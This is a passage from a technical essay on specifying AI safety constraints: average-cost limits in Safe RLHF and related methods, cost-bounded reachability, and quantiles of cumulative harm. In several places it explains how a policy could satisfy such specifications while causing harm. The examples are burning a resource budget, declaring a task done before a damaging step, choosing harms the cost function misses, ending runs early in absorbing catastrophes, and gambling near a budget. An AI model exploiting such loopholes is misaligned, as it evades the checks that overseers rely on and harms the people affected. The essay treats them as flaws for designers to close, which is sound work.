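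Large systems have too many states for a linear program, so engineers use a Lagrange multiplier instead. They set a penalty λ for each unit of cost and train the system to maximise reward minus λ times cost. Because rewards and costs both add up over the steps, existing learning algorithms can treat this difference as an ordinary reward and need little change. The engineers raise λ if the average cost is above the limit and lower it if the average cost is below. In the example, λ settles at about 0.058, the value at which the first and last policies score equally. Raising the budget by one unit would raise the probability of finishing by the same amount. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness". In that paper's setting, the expected cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary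 search finds the right λ.

The system can exceed the limit while λ is still adjusting. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it does if the system is learning in the real world. The method by Vignola and colleagues in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by requiring the expected cost to stay below the limit in every episode of training. They have to assume that at least one policy is already safe under every model of the world that they consider plausible.

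Many versions replace the horizon with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of harm at every step. This is sometimes an improvement. Policy E passes test 2 with a score of 0 because its loss comes at step 101, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed horizon, that loss would count as about 3.7 million units and the policy would fail. Discounting can still make a later loss negligible, however. With a factor of 0.9, the same loss at step 300 would count as 0.0000002 units.

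With or without discounting, the limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it. Chen and colleagues note that their expected-reward operators do not rule out runs with arbitrarily large totals.

### Averaging over runs

Policy B passes test 2 with an expected harm of 4, although its probability of entering a harm state, 0.004, is four times what test 1 allows. The 99.6% of runs without harm bring down the average.

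A loss of L units can occur with probability up to 5/L if the policy does no other harm. This is 0.005 for a loss of 1,000 units and 0.0000005 for a loss of 10 million. By Markov's inequality, the same limit applies to the probability of losing at least L units under any distribution of non-negative harm. The allowed probability is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the loss, but someone who thinks that one large disaster is worse than a thousand small accidents with the same total would want it to fall faster.

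The simplest fix is to also apply test 1, which policy B fails. If a developer wants to keep a single number, it could lower the limit from 5 to 1. Policy B would fail, but a system could do no more than 0.01 units of ordinary harm per step. Alternatively, the developer could count every event of 1,000 units or more as five times as harmful. Policy B's score would rise to 20, and no policy could pass with a harm-state probability above 0.001, while the allowance for ordinary harm would stay at 5. But the score would no longer estimate actual harm.

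Researchers in safe reinforcement learning sometimes assign a cost of 1 to every visit to an unsafe state and 0 to everything else. The expected number of visits is never lower than the probability of at least one visit, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability is hard to optimise directly, while the expected number of visits has the additive form that the algorithms need. This limit can be much too strict, however, because a run that spends 50 steps in an unsafe state counts 50 times.

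### Capped prices

Wachi and colleagues assume that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. They say this loses no generality, which is true if the modeller divides every cost and the limit by the same number. In the running example, dividing by 10 million turns the largest loss into 1, a loss of 1,000 into 0.0001 and the limit of 5 into 0.0000005, and every policy passes or fails as before.

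The trouble starts when a modeller cuts costs off at 1, or uses 1 to mean "a violation occurred", and keeps a limit suited to small violations. This is how the five policies would score if each step with any harm cost 1:

| Policy | Expected harm | Expected cost with a cap of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,000 | 0.0005 |
| B | 4 | 0.004 |
| C | 1,500 | 100 |
| D | 900 | 100 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Policy A now looks safer than policy B and 200,000 times safer than policy D, even though D never loses more than 900 units. A system could lose 10 million units once in every run and still meet a limit of 5, because it would score only 1.

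Papers commonly assume that costs have a maximum. Vignola and colleagues do so for robots, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the cost of a language-model response between a negative and a positive limit. Many proofs need a maximum, and it does no damage if the worst outcome is assigned the highest cost and all other costs are scaled in proportion. In practice, though, this scaling can make the costs of ordinary violations so small that they may have little effect on a learning algorithm. It is better to give each class of harm its own cost and its own limit, which the constrained decision process allows. One limit could cover routine losses and another events above a million units. The top class still needs a largest possible loss, and people dispute whether a catastrophe such as human extinction has one.

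### Early absorption

An absorbing state is a state that a run can never leave. Modellers make many catastrophes absorbing because they have nothing further to describe once the plant has exploded or the robot has fallen down the stairs. If no cost accumulates in the absorbing state, an early catastrophe can have a lower total cost than a long period of careful work.

Suppose careful operation causes 0.04 units of harm at every step, from wear or minor errors, for a total of 4 over 100 steps. A second policy enters an absorbing catastrophe at step 1, to which the modeller assigns a harm of 3. No further harm accrues, so its total is 3. Both policies pass test 2, and the catastrophic one ranks as safer. If the limit were 3.5, only the catastrophic policy would pass. A system that learns under such a limit would have an incentive to end the run quickly.

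A harm value of 3 for a catastrophe seems absurdly low compared with the ordinary losses, but a cap of 1 per step would make it even lower.

The modeller can fix the costs in two ways. One is to keep adding cost for as long as the run stays in the catastrophe, which makes sense if people go on suffering from it. At 3 units per step, the second policy's total would be 300. The other is to add the whole cost on entry. It then has to be above 4 for careful operation to rank as safer, and above 5 for a catastrophe that is certain to happen to fail test 2. Just exceeding these minimums isn't enough to make catastrophes rare, since a cost of 6 would still permit one with probability 0.8. Limiting the probability to 0.001 takes a cost of 5,000 or a separate probability threshold.

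Extending the horizon does not help, because careful operation accumulates more harm while the harm assigned to the catastrophe stays the same. Over 1,000 steps, careful operation would accumulate a total harm of 40, so even a catastrophe assigned a harm of 30 would count as less harmful.

### Safe RLHF

Language models provide evidence about how limits on averages work in practice. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

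In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm independently, labelling a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model was trained to assign positive costs to harmful responses and negative costs to harmless ones.

Safe RLHF started from the constraint that every possible response to every prompt should have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the paper replaced it with a limit on the average cost over prompts and responses, tightened by an adjustable margin. During training, a Lagrange multiplier balanced helpfulness against this limit. The horizon was a single response, since the method did not cover conversations with several turns.

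The method was tested on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts collected before the second and third. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Seven fixed penalties for harm, from 0.01 to 100, all performed worse than the adjustable multiplier. The very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other.

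If harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset the costs of harmful ones in the cumulative total. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, where harm is never negative. PRISM requires non-negative costs for its cumulative operator.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their smallest example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

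They then tested whether this happens in training, starting with a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the constraint was already satisfied and the algorithm could optimize for helpfulness. They compared this with their own method, RePO, which counts a negative cost as 0. A harmless answer then cannot offset an unsafe one, and the average can reach 0 only if practically every answer is safe. The penalty for unsafe answers can rise during training, up to a maximum, but never falls. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

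In a larger experiment, they trained two models and measured the average cost and the share of safe answers. They measured once with the cost model, which treats an answer as safe if its cost is at most 0, and once with GPT-4 as a judge.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
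| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Under Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, but the cost model still rated about 23% of its answers unsafe, and GPT-4 rated 54% unsafe. Removing the credit for harmless answers made a large difference.

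The cost-model figures may make both methods look safer than they are, because the same cost model guided their training. GPT-4 judged answers to a different mix of prompts, so the choice of judge does not fully explain the gap between the two columns. GPT-4 judged 28% to 31% of RePO's answers unsafe, so RePO did not meet its own constraint of safety on every prompt.

Averaging over prompts would be a problem even without negative costs. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model always helps, at a cost of 20 each time. This raises the average cost by only 0.002, so whether the model passes depends mostly on its responses to the other prompts.

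### Replacing or strengthening the average

Safe RLHF's constraint is still a common starting point. The language-model experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the "standard constrained RLHF objective". Researchers have since changed it in several ways, some of which still constrain the average cost.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for the error in estimating a model's average cost from a sample. The method splits the prompts into two sets. On the first, it trains the model to keep a pessimistic cost estimate, the measured average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, within the limit. On the second, it computes an upper confidence bound on the true average cost. If that bound is within the limit, the method returns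 the model, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The paper proves that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a value the developer chooses in advance.

With that probability set at 10%, they ran 30 trials on a small model and the method never returned an unsafe one, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. In a separate comparison across five increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF's model exceeded the two strictest and theirs met all five, though they ran each comparison only once. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users will send the same mix of prompts after deployment. The second assumption may fail if users try to get around the safeguards. "Unsafe" still means that the average cost is too high, so a model can pass with high confidence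 if its good answers offset its bad ones.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on any amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R. Breaking the limit can gain the best policy at most R in helpfulness, so the penalty times the violation cannot exceed R. A penalty of R/ε therefore keeps the violation at or below ε. With R = 10 and a tolerated violation of 0.1, the penalty is 100. If scores can also go down to −R, the penalty must double. The guarantee covers only the exact optimum, which training may not find. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty without calculating R.

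Despite their paper's title, Pandit and colleagues rectify the average cost and not the cost of each answer. Their method applies no penalty as long as the average is acceptable, whereas RePO counts every unsafe answer, however many safe ones there are. They state that they enforce safety in expectation and not per sample because a constraint on the worst possible response would make training brittle.

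They also criticise how Safe RLHF scores harm. Its cost model learns partly from comparisons, so when both responses in a pair are harmless, it is still trained to score one as more harmful than the other. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and the comparisons can push a safe response's score into the unsafe range. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this response a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and theirs gave it 0.05.

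Their own cost model learns from labels alone and returns a number between 0 and 1. That makes it better at recognising harm, but the maximum cost is the same for an insult as for a response that could help someone kill thousands of people.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. The model generates several complete responses, and they use their shadow price for harm, described above, to choose between them. They calibrate the price on a small set of prompts, which takes much less computation than retraining. They describe the result as the same soft limit on expected cost that Safe RLHF provides.

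Other researchers give more weight to bad answers. The training objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average over a worst fraction of responses, so good answers outside that fraction cannot offset the bad ones in it.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) presents RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD requires first-order stochastic dominance relative to a reference model. This means that at every cost level c, the new model's probability of a cost of c or more must be no higher than the reference model's, so its exceedance curve never rises above the reference curve. A reduction in minor harm therefore cannot offset an increase in severe harm. In the paper's experiments, RAD produced fewer harmful answers than methods that limit the average cost, with similar helpfulness. Several variants were also safer on types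 of prompt that differed from the training data.

Dominance is a demanding requirement. Policy A's exceedance curve is lower than policy B's up to 1,000 units and higher above that, so neither policy dominates the other. A developer that used A as its reference could not switch to B, even though A's expected harm is 1,250 times B's.

The constraint also depends on the reference model. If that model produces a catastrophic answer with probability 0.004, the new model is allowed to do so with the same probability. And since the comparison covers all prompts together, the new model can be more dangerous on one prompt if it is safer on another by the same amount.

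## Reaching a state within a cost budget

A limit on average harm does not specify how often a run's harm can go far above the average. Engineers can limit that frequency directly with cost-bounded reachability, the probability that a run reaches a target state before its accumulated cost exceeds a budget. They can use it in two ways, depending on whether the cost represents a resource or harm.

### A resource budget and a harm budget

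With a resource budget, the cost is something the AI system uses up, such as actions, computing time or money, and the target is a harm state. Suppose a developer wants the probability of harm during the first 10,000 actions to be at most 0.001. The formula is:

`P<=0.001 ( true U<=10000 "harm" )`

U stands for "until", and `true` means there is no condition on the states before the target. The formula works like test 1, except that the number after U limits accumulated cost instead of steps. If every step costs 1, the two are the same.

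Counting actions instead of hours makes sense for software, whose speed can change. Suppose each action leads to harm with probability 0.0000001. At 10,000 actions a day, the risk is just under 0.001 a day. If faster hardware lets the agent take 100,000 actions a day, the daily risk rises to about 0.01, and a proof about one day of operation no longer holds. A proof about 10,000 actions still holds, but it now covers only 2.4 hours. Estimating the risk per year therefore also requires knowing how fast the system uses its budget.

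With a harm budget, the cost is harm itself and the target is the end of the task:

`P>=0.999 ( true U<=999 "done" )`

The inequality is reversed because reaching the target is now desirable. The system must finish its task with at most 999 units of harm in at least 99.9% of runs. If the policy is unknown, the verifier uses the lowest probability any policy could produce, whereas for a resource budget it uses the highest.

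Test 3 is a harm budget with "step 100" as the target. The modeller adds a step counter to the state and labels the states in which it has reached 100:

`P>=0.999 ( true U<=999 "step 100" )`

Policies A, D and E pass, with probabilities of 0.9995, 1 and 1. Policies B and C fail, with 0.996 and 0.

### PRCTL, CSRL and MRMC

Formulas of this kind come from work on the performance of computer systems, where the cost was usually time or energy. PCTL, the logic behind test 1, can limit the number of steps but cannot express costs. Its extension PRCTL adds them, and Andova, Hermanns and Katoen described in 2003 how to check PRCTL formulas. A related logic, CSRL, covers models in which transitions happen at random moments in continuous time. It goes back to a 2000 paper by Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen.

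Katoen, Khattri and Zapreev, in *A Markov Reward Model Checker*, presented MRMC, a tool that supports both logics. One of their example requirements is that the system reaches a goal state within n steps, through permitted states only and with an accumulated reward of at most r, with a probability above 0.92. In the syntax of MRMC, a formula can have one range for the number of steps and another for the cost, so test 3 needs no step counter:

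`P{>=0.999}[ tt U[100,100][0,999] tt ]`

Here `tt` means "true". The formula requires that after exactly 100 steps, the total harm is between 0 and 999, whatever state the run is in.

MRMC works on Markov chains, so an engineer can use it only if the policy is already part of the model. It also accepts only whole-number costs. To include a harm of 0.25 units, the engineer would have to multiply every cost and the budget by 4, which makes the computation longer.

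### Unfolding the model

The traditional way to compute the probability is to unfold the model, which means making the running total of cost part of each state. A model with a million states and a budget of 1,000 then grows to about a billion states. Storing one eight-byte probability per state takes 8 gigabytes instead of 8 megabytes, not counting the transitions.

Hahn and Hartmanns measured this growth on a PC with 16 gigabytes of memory. One of their models describes two stations sending data over a shared network, with time as the cost. It has 96,000 states, but the unfolded model for a budget of 3,695 time units had 191 million and took 18 minutes to build. Several larger models did not finish within their 30-minute limit.

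They avoid this by working through the budget in order. Let f(b, s) be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s with b units of budget left, and let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in s. Then:

- If b is negative, f(b, s) = 0.
- If s is a target state and b is not negative, f(b, s) = 1.
- Otherwise, f(b, s) is the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × f(b − c(s, a), s′).

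The verifier computes f for every state with a budget of 0, then with a budget of 1, and so on. An action that costs nothing leads to a state with the same budget, so the verifier repeats the calculation for each budget until the values converge. If every cost is 0 or 1, it needs to keep only the values for the previous budget.

For the six-line model, with "done" as the target, the method gives these results from "start":

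| Budget | Highest probability of finishing within it | Policy that achieves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | any |
| 5 to 7 | 0.3 | safe |
| 8 to 9 | 0.5 | risk |
| 10 to 12 | 0.51 | safe, then safe again |
| 13 to 14 | 0.65 | safe, then risk |

A developer who asked only about a budget of 13 would get the other rows without extra computation. If the policy is fixed, the rows together form the distribution of the total cost. Otherwise, there may be no single policy whose distribution matches the curve that the rows form. In the six-line model, a policy has to start with "safe" to reach 0.3 at a budget of 5 and with "risk" to reach 0.5 at a budget of 8. This is a counterexample to Hahn and Hartmanns, who write that a single policy is best for every budget, so that the curve is the distribution of that policy. The curve is still a valid limit for every policy at every budget.

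The other two methods first shrink the model by replacing the states between one unit of cost and the next with direct jumps, so that every remaining transition costs 1. The ordinary step-by-step recursion then works, with units of cost in place of steps. One method lists every simple policy between two units of cost, and the other removes states one at a time and redistributes their probabilities. The second was faster in every case.

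On the network model that had taken 18 minutes to unfold, the budget-by-budget method needed 23 seconds and 66 megabytes. On a larger version, it took 21 minutes and 0.6 gigabytes, while the state-removal method took three and a half minutes and 3.8 gigabytes. The state-removal method ran out of memory on two of the largest models tested.

Two difficulties matter more for harm than for network delays. All three methods assume that each transition costs 0 or 1, so a cost of 500 becomes a chain of 500 transitions, and a model with many large losses grows even without unfolding. Small numerical errors can also add up as the verifier moves from one budget to the next. By default, their tool stops refining the values for a budget when the remaining change is below 0.000001. An error of that size at each of 1,000 budgets would add up to 0.001, which is all that test 3 allows, so engineers would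 need a much smaller tolerance.

### How hard the problem is

Even with these methods, the computation takes longer as the budget grows. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They measured the size of a problem by the number of digits needed to write it down, so raising the budget from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds only three digits to the problem's size.

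| Policy | Can a run return to an earlier state? | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| known | no | PP-complete |
| known | yes | in PSPACE, and at least as hard as PosSLP |
| open | no | PSPACE-complete |
| open | yes | EXP-complete |

PP contains every problem in NP, the class that includes many famously hard puzzles. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after an enormous amount of time. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number. An EXP-complete problem provably has no fast general algorithm. The EXP-completeness result covers formulas that combine several limits on the total cost. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is easier with a single upper limit.

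If the modeller adds a step counter for a fixed horizon, no state can recur, so test 3 belongs in the first or third row. In practice, the running time is roughly proportional to the budget's numerical value. A budget of 1,000,000 takes about a thousand times as long as one of 1,000, although it has only three more digits.

Engineers can therefore save time by measuring harm in coarser units. The result stays valid if they round every harm up, but they may reject acceptable policies. If they measure in tens, policy D's 9 units per step become 10, its total rises from 900 to 1,000, and it fails test 3. Rounding down would turn the 9 units into 0, so the policy would appear to cause no harm.

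Two related questions are much easier. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) notes that an algorithm can find the policy with the lowest expected cost in polynomial time, however large the numbers are. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) gives a fast algorithm for the case where the required probability is exactly 0 or 1, which resembles the standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. So checking that practically every run stays within a harm budget takes little computation, but checking that 99.9% of runs do takes a lot. Ummels and Baier's paper is mainly about the reverse question of finding the budget for a given probability. That budget is a quantile.

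### Several budgets at once

Developers can give each kind of harm its own budget instead of converting every kind into the same unit. They then have to decide whether 99.9% of runs should stay within all the budgets at once, or within each budget considered separately. With three budgets, the second requirement would allow up to 0.3% of runs to exceed at least one.

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014), by Randour, Raskin and Sankur, covers separate probability limits for several costs. The method unfolds the model, keeping a running total for each kind of cost, and merges copies with the same state and totals. Even after merging, two budgets of 1,000 produce about a million copies of every state. Solving the unfolded model takes time exponential in the number of limits, which is tolerable for three limits but not for fifty.

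In 2018, Hartmanns, Junges, Katoen and Quatmann extended the budget-by-budget approach to several costs, and they published a longer account in *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020). Their algorithm needs less memory because it solves a small problem for each combination of remaining budgets, starting with the smallest, instead of building the whole unfolded model. It also finds the policies with the best trade-offs, for example between a lower risk of injuries and a lower risk of financial loss. The number of combinations still multiplies with each extra budget.

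### Burning the resource budget

A policy can meet a resource-budget bound by wasting the resource. Suppose an agent requests the current time 10,000 times, which takes a few seconds, and then causes a loss of 10 million units. The probability of harm within its first 10,000 actions is 0, but the policy fails test 1 if all of this happens within 100 steps. An agent can make 10,000 requests as quickly as its hardware allows, but it cannot make a clock run faster. It can still wait for a fixed horizon to pass.

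PRCTL allows a time limit in the formula, but a formula such as `tt U[0,100][0,10000] harm` counts harm only if it happens within both 100 steps and 10,000 units of cost. An agent that spends its whole budget in the first step would still score 0. The developer therefore needs two separate bounds, one for the period and one for the budget.

The more direct fix is to cut the system off when the budget runs out. A cloud provider can suspend an account, or a gatekeeper can refuse further actions, without having to trust the agent. The model then has to include whatever continues after the cut-off, such as scheduled jobs or instructions the agent has already sent to other machines. If the system must keep running, the developer could instead require that, from any state it can reach, the probability of harm in the next 10,000 actions is at most 0.001. The agent that wastes its actions asking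 for the time fails this test, because harm is certain once it has finished. A careful system might also fail because of a rare state, such as a brake failure, from which nobody could get the risk below 0.001.

Setting an action's cost too high makes a resource budget less safe, because the budget runs out sooner and the bound covers less. With a harm budget, the dangerous mistake is setting the cost too low.

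### Harm after the task is done

Haase and Kiefer assume that a run never leaves the target state and accumulates no cost there. Otherwise, a run could visit the target several times with different total costs, and there would be no obvious way to choose between them. The assumption is harmless for a travel plan, because the cost of the journey ends on arrival. It may not hold for an AI system, because the system, or anything it has built, may continue to act after the task is finished.

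Suppose an agent causes no harm through step 10, when it reports that its task is done, and then loses 1,000,000 units at step 11. The probability of reaching "done" within a budget of 999 is still 1, because the budget covers only losses up to that report. Such a bound also gives a system a reason to declare the task finished before it carries out the dangerous part.

Using "step 100" as the target fixes this example, because the loss at step 11 then counts. If the task's duration varies, the modeller can define the target as "the task is done and the system has been off for 50 steps", which leaves time for delayed effects to appear. Any fixed ending still leaves later harm uncounted, as Policy E shows.

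### Harm without a price

A harm budget limits only the harm that the cost function measures. Suppose an agent has two jobs, and can do each by either deleting a customer's files or publishing them. Deleting a set of files has a cost of 600 units. Publishing a set causes 5,000 units of real harm, but the modeller overlooked this, so its measured cost is 0. With a budget of 999, the agent can't delete both sets, because the total would be 1,200. It can publish both, because the measured total is 0, although the real total is 10,000. Lowering the budget would push the agent further towards publishing.

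One fix is to give every irreversible effect a default cost of 1,000 until someone has assessed it. A single unassessed effect would then use up the whole budget, so the system could not get around the bound by finding a harm that was missing from the list. However, many harmless actions will count as violations at first, and people will have to review them. The fix also works only if the world model includes a variable for the effect. If it has no variable for whether files are public, publishing them changes nothing in the model, so the modeller cannot assign a cost to it.

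### Safe shutdown as failure

If the target of a harm-budget formula is "done", a run that stops safely fails the formula just as a disastrous run does, because neither reaches the target within budget. Randour and PRISM both assign infinite cost to runs that never reach the target. This makes sense for someone trying to get to work, but it can penalise an AI system for being cautious.

Suppose a sensor fails in 2% of runs. A careful policy stops when the sensor fails, causing no harm, and otherwise finishes the task. A reckless policy carries on without the sensor and loses 10 million units in 4% of those cases. In all other runs it finishes the task with no harm.

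| Policy | Finishes within the harm budget | Probability of losing 10 million | Result with a limit of 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| careful | 0.98 | 0 | fails |
| reckless | 0.9992 | 0.0008 | passes |

If a developer removed the penalty by looking only at the runs that finish, a policy could avoid reaching the target once its cost had grown too high, as Haase and Kiefer point out. For example, a policy would score 1 if it caused 1,500 units of harm in 10% of runs, abandoned the task in each of those runs, and finished the rest within budget.

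A better formula requires the system to be "done or safely stopped" within the harm budget. The careful policy then scores 1, and the reckless one still scores 0.9992. A system that stops immediately would also score 1, so the developer needs a separate requirement for usefulness, such as finishing at least 95% of its tasks. The modeller also has to establish that the stopped state is safe.

The problem does not arise when the target is "step 100", because every run reaches step 100 whether or not the system is still working. A run that stops safely at step 40 still reaches step 100, with a low total cost.

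### Gambling with what is left of the budget

Even if the target and costs are right, a harm budget can favor a policy that takes risks when it is about to exceed the budget. Haase and Kiefer give an example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The policy then chooses between an action that costs exactly 3 and one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

After a first cost of 1, the fixed cost of 3 brings the total to 4, which is within budget. After a first cost of 3, it brings the total to 6, which is over budget, while the gamble brings it to either 4 or 9. The policy most likely to stay within budget therefore takes the fixed cost in the first case and gambles in the second, and it succeeds with probability 0.75. Always taking the fixed cost succeeds with probability only 0.5, but its average cost is 5 instead of 5.25 and its total never exceeds 6.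 The policy that gambles would still be the most likely to stay within budget if the gamble could cost 6 million instead of 6.

In another of their constructions, used in a proof about how hard the problem is, each unit of cost brings a small chance of finishing the task, and a run that has not finished by the last step goes over budget. The best policy there aims to use up the whole budget. If an AI system can likewise work faster by causing a little harm, it may treat a budget of 999 units as a target.

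Developers can reduce both problems by also limiting average harm. Randour illustrates this combination with a commuter who can drive, cycle or take a train that may be delayed repeatedly.

| Policy | Average time | Longest possible time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| drive | 33 minutes | 71 minutes |
| cycle | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| take the train, but cycle after three delays | about 37 minutes | 58 minutes |

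The last policy has the lowest average time of any that never takes more than an hour. Taking the train and always waiting gives the highest chance of arriving within 40 minutes, 99%, but there is no limit on how long the trip could take. If the minutes were units of harm, the third policy would have both a hard cap and a low average. Randour reports that checking the two together is harder than checking either one alone, and that the time it takes grows with the size of the numbers, as it does for a harm budget.

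## Quantiles and averages over the worst outcomes

A developer who doesn't know what harm budget is reasonable can set only an acceptable probability of exceeding the budget, then find the smallest budget that meets it. That budget is a quantile of cumulative harm.

### Leaving the budget blank

Ummels and Baier got the question from colleagues who work on operating systems. One of their example queries asks for the shortest time r such that, however the system schedules its programs, a program waits no longer than r for a shared resource with probability above 0.9. In their notation, a question mark takes the place of the budget. For harm over 100 steps, the query is:

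`P>=0.999 ( true U<=? "step 100" )`

The quantile is the smallest budget b such that cumulative harm stays at or below b with probability at least 0.999, whatever the policy. Designers who can still choose the policy look for the smallest budget that at least one policy can meet with the required probability. In the six-line model with "done" as the target, a budget of 8 is enough to finish with probability 0.5, but finishing with probability 0.6 takes a budget of 13.

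Randour points out that a commuter deciding whether to buy a yearly train pass should look at the average journey time, but on the morning of an important meeting should take the route that is guaranteed not to be late. A quantile is a compromise between an average and a full guarantee, since it gives a guarantee that holds on all but a stated share of days.

Test 4 puts a limit on the answer to the query, and it holds exactly when test 3 does:

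- Test 3 requires that C, the cumulative harm, reaches 1,000 with probability at most 0.001.
- Harm comes in whole units, so this means that C is at most 999 with probability at least 0.999.
- That is true exactly when the smallest b that C stays within with probability 0.999 is itself at most 999.
- This b is the 0.999-quantile, and test 4 requires it to be below 1,000.

Ummels and Baier prove more generally that a formula with budget r holds exactly when the quantile is at most r. This equivalence also holds for fractional costs, because a finite model has only finitely many possible totals below any given number. Tests 3 and 4 can disagree if harm varies continuously. Suppose harm is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 with probability 0.999 and is 2,000 otherwise. The probability of reaching 1,000 is exactly 0.001, which passes test 3, but the quantile is 1,000, which fails test 4.

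In the running example, test 4 gives the same verdicts as test 3, but the verifier reports a different number. For policy A, it reports a probability of 0.0005 under test 3, which is half the limit, and a quantile of 0 under test 4. For policy D, it reports a probability of 0 under test 3 and a quantile of 900 under test 4, so the developer can see that every run comes close to the limit.

### Searching for the quantile

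The verifier could try budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first one that reaches the required probability. Without a fixed horizon, it also needs a rule for when to stop searching, because a run may never reach its target and then no budget is large enough.

Ummels and Baier solve this by proving an upper bound on any finite quantile. Suppose n states can occur before the target, the largest cost of any state is c, and no transition probability has a denominator above m. From any state that can still reach the target, a run gets there within n steps with probability at least 1/mⁿ, at a cost of at most nc. So for every additional nc of cost, at least 1/mⁿ of the runs that could still reach the target do so. After k × mⁿ such increments, the share of runs that could still reach the target but have not is below e⁻ᵏ. The verifier can therefore stop at a budget of k × n × c × mⁿ, where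 k grows as the required probability approaches the highest achievable one.

This limit is usually far above the actual quantile. With four states, a largest cost of 6 and probabilities in tenths, the limit is 240,000 when k = 1. The six-line model is about this size, and its quantile for a probability of 0.6 was 13. The limit also grows exponentially with the number of states, so the search can take exponential time for a decision process.

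The search is faster for a Markov chain, where the policy is already fixed. A run that spends exactly 2r units must first spend r, so the verifier can compute the probabilities for 2r by combining those for r with themselves. A budget of a million takes about 20 doublings instead of a million steps, and the verifier can find the quantile by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers.

However, like Hahn and Hartmanns's methods, this one splits large costs into steps of 1, so a possible loss of 10 million units adds about 10 million states. A developer who only wants to know whether the quantile is below 1,000 can record every larger loss as 1,000, but the verifier then cannot return a quantile above 1,000.

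The problem is NP-hard even for Markov chains. Haase and Kiefer's hardness results also apply, because once you know the quantile, you can immediately check any budget against it.

Ummels and Baier leave open the case where every policy must reach the target with at least probability p, and p is exactly the lowest probability of ever reaching it under any policy. In their example, p is one half and the quantile depends on a single transition probability. The quantile is 69 when that probability is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. A fixed horizon removes this difficulty, because a run of 100 steps cannot lose more than 100 times the largest loss in one step.

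### What a quantile leaves free

Policy A has a 0.999-quantile of 0 because 99.95% of its runs cause no harm. If its rare loss were 10 billion units instead of 10 million, the quantile would still be 0. A system that satisfies test 4 can cause any amount of harm in one run out of a thousand.

As with a harm budget, harm just below the limit is not penalized, so policy D passes although it loses 900 units in every run.

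The quantile can also jump after a small change in probability. Policy A's quantile is 0 as long as its probability of a loss is at most 0.001, but it becomes 10 million if that probability rises to 0.0011. A developer who sees a quantile of 0 can't tell whether the system is harmless or has a probability of disaster just under 0.001.

A developer can exploit this by dividing a system into parts. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.0006 probability of causing 10 million units of harm. A developer who verified them separately would report a quantile of 0 for each, and both would pass test 4. But the probability that at least one of them causes this harm is about 0.0012, so the quantile of their combined harm is 10 million. Artzner and colleagues (1999) wanted financial risk measures to rule this out, because otherwise a firm could reduce its capital requirement by splitting into separate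 companies.

### The average over the worst runs

The worst-case average is the average harm over a stated worst fraction of runs, here the worst 0.1%. Unlike the quantile, it depends on the size of the losses beyond that point.

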